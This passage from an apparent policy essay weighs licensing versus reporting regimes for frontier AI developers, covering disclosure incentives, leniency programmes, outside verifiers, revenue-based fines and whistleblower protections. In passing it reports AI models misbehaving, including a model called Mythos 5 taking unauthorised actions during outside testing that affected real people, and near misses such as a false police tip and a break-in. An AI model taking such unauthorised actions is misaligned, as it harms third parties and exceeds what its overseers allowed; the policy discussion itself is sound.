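Supporters of licensing argue that a regulator needs power before release because it has much less influence afterwards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency like the FDA that would weigh an AI system's risks and benefits before wide deployment. Carpenter and Ezell explain that firms follow a regulator's testing rules because it can refuse approval. A licensing agency could use the same power to demand a full record of incidents before each new release.

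Opponents reply that a government can require reports without requiring a licence. California already does, and a federal advisory committee has recommended a reporting system for AI modelled on the FDA's database of adverse events. Some critics would rely on lawsuits, companies' own rules or general duties of care. Another objection, made in the White House order, is that heavy regulation would slow American innovation. On honesty alone, opponents have a good argument, because a firm has less to lose by reporting a flaw if the report can't end its right to sell. The June ban strengthens this argument, because if officials can stop sales without publishing their reasons, developers have to allow for a severe reaction to even a narrow flaw.

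A costly licence might also protect the largest companies from new competitors, which would increase V. But competition could discourage disclosure too, because a developer would lose ground to its rivals with every week of delay. Anthropic says it wants the whole industry to adopt a verifiable way of slowing down together. If all the leading developers had to pause when one of them reported a serious flaw, the one that reported it would lose less ground. But a developer that had fallen behind could then gain by exaggerating a danger, since its report would stop everyone's work.

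Carpenter and Ezell note that approval exists alongside lawsuits and other kinds of regulation in many industries, and they take no position on whether it is the most efficient system. Under a reporting duty alone, a developer loses little by reporting a flaw, but the regulator has little to take away from a firm that conceals one. A licence increases both what a developer loses by reporting a flaw and what it loses if it is caught hiding one. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the developer is to be caught and how the regulator responds to honest reports.

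### Designing a licence that rewards disclosure

One way to keep d low is to send reports to a body that can't revoke the licence, as pilots do when they report to NASA. The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential but send them to an under secretary who also advises the Secretary of Commerce on whether to suspend a model. A separate body could collect reports of near misses, such as the false police tip or a break-in that did little damage, and warn other developers. Such warnings would be useful because several companies' models misbehaved in similar ways in 2026. This arrangement would be unsuitable for a flaw that might kill people, because no government could reasonably keep that report from the officials able to stop the danger.

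Leniency would help most with incidents that developers have not yet looked for. Anthropic has acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts before July. The government could offer developers a low, known penalty for incidents they find in old records and report within a fixed period, as the EPA did with chemical studies in 1991. It would also need to make developers keep the records and search them regularly afterwards. Southwest Airlines' abuse of leniency shows that the regulator should check that developers have fixed the problems they report.

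Outside access has the best evidence behind it, because outsiders exposed both the wiki posts and the behaviour that AISI observed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to their staff, systems and unedited records. The organisation would report to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months, so the developer couldn't edit the findings first. It would also have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

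However, the developer would choose its verifier and pay it, just as Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unsafe. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove one reason to be careful. A stronger design would have the government assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.

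Outside testing has its own risks. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations. AISI has since ended that practice. Testers also need access to the developer's files, because some problems, such as training a model on its own reasoning, may be visible only there.

Penalties that grow with revenue would affect large developers more than the bill's daily fines, but they would have to be very high. In the example with a $10 billion licence, the fine would need to be about 20% of the licence's value to make the developer disclose the flaw. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue. If the licence were worth one year's revenue, a 3% fine would be far too little on its own. A higher chance of exposure could lead the developer to disclose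 even without a fine, which is another argument for outside access.

A regulator could also punish concealment by delaying the developer's next model, much as the FDA stopped reviewing some of Ranbaxy's applications. This penalty grows automatically with what the developer has at stake. The regulator would have to reserve this penalty for developers that hid something, since a delay after every report would discourage reporting.

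Employees are the most likely source of evidence about flaws that arise in training. California protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections leave out many others who might notice a flaw, such as a contractor or an engineer who doesn't work on safety. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

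The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. It would let any member of the public, including a developer's employee, send the Commerce Department a confidential report. But the department would have to review only the reports from developers, so it could leave an employee's warning unread. The bill doesn't list whistleblower protection among the subjects where it would override state law, so California's protections would probably survive.

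Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade employees to report a flaw, given what whistleblowers in the drug industry went through. The False Claims Act would help AI employees only if the hidden flaw affected something the government had paid for, such as a model an agency uses under contract. An AI licensing law could instead pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty for concealment, whoever bought the model. With fines of $1 million a day, even a modest share could be worth more than several years' salary, and the developer would know that every engineer who saw the flaw had a reason to report it.
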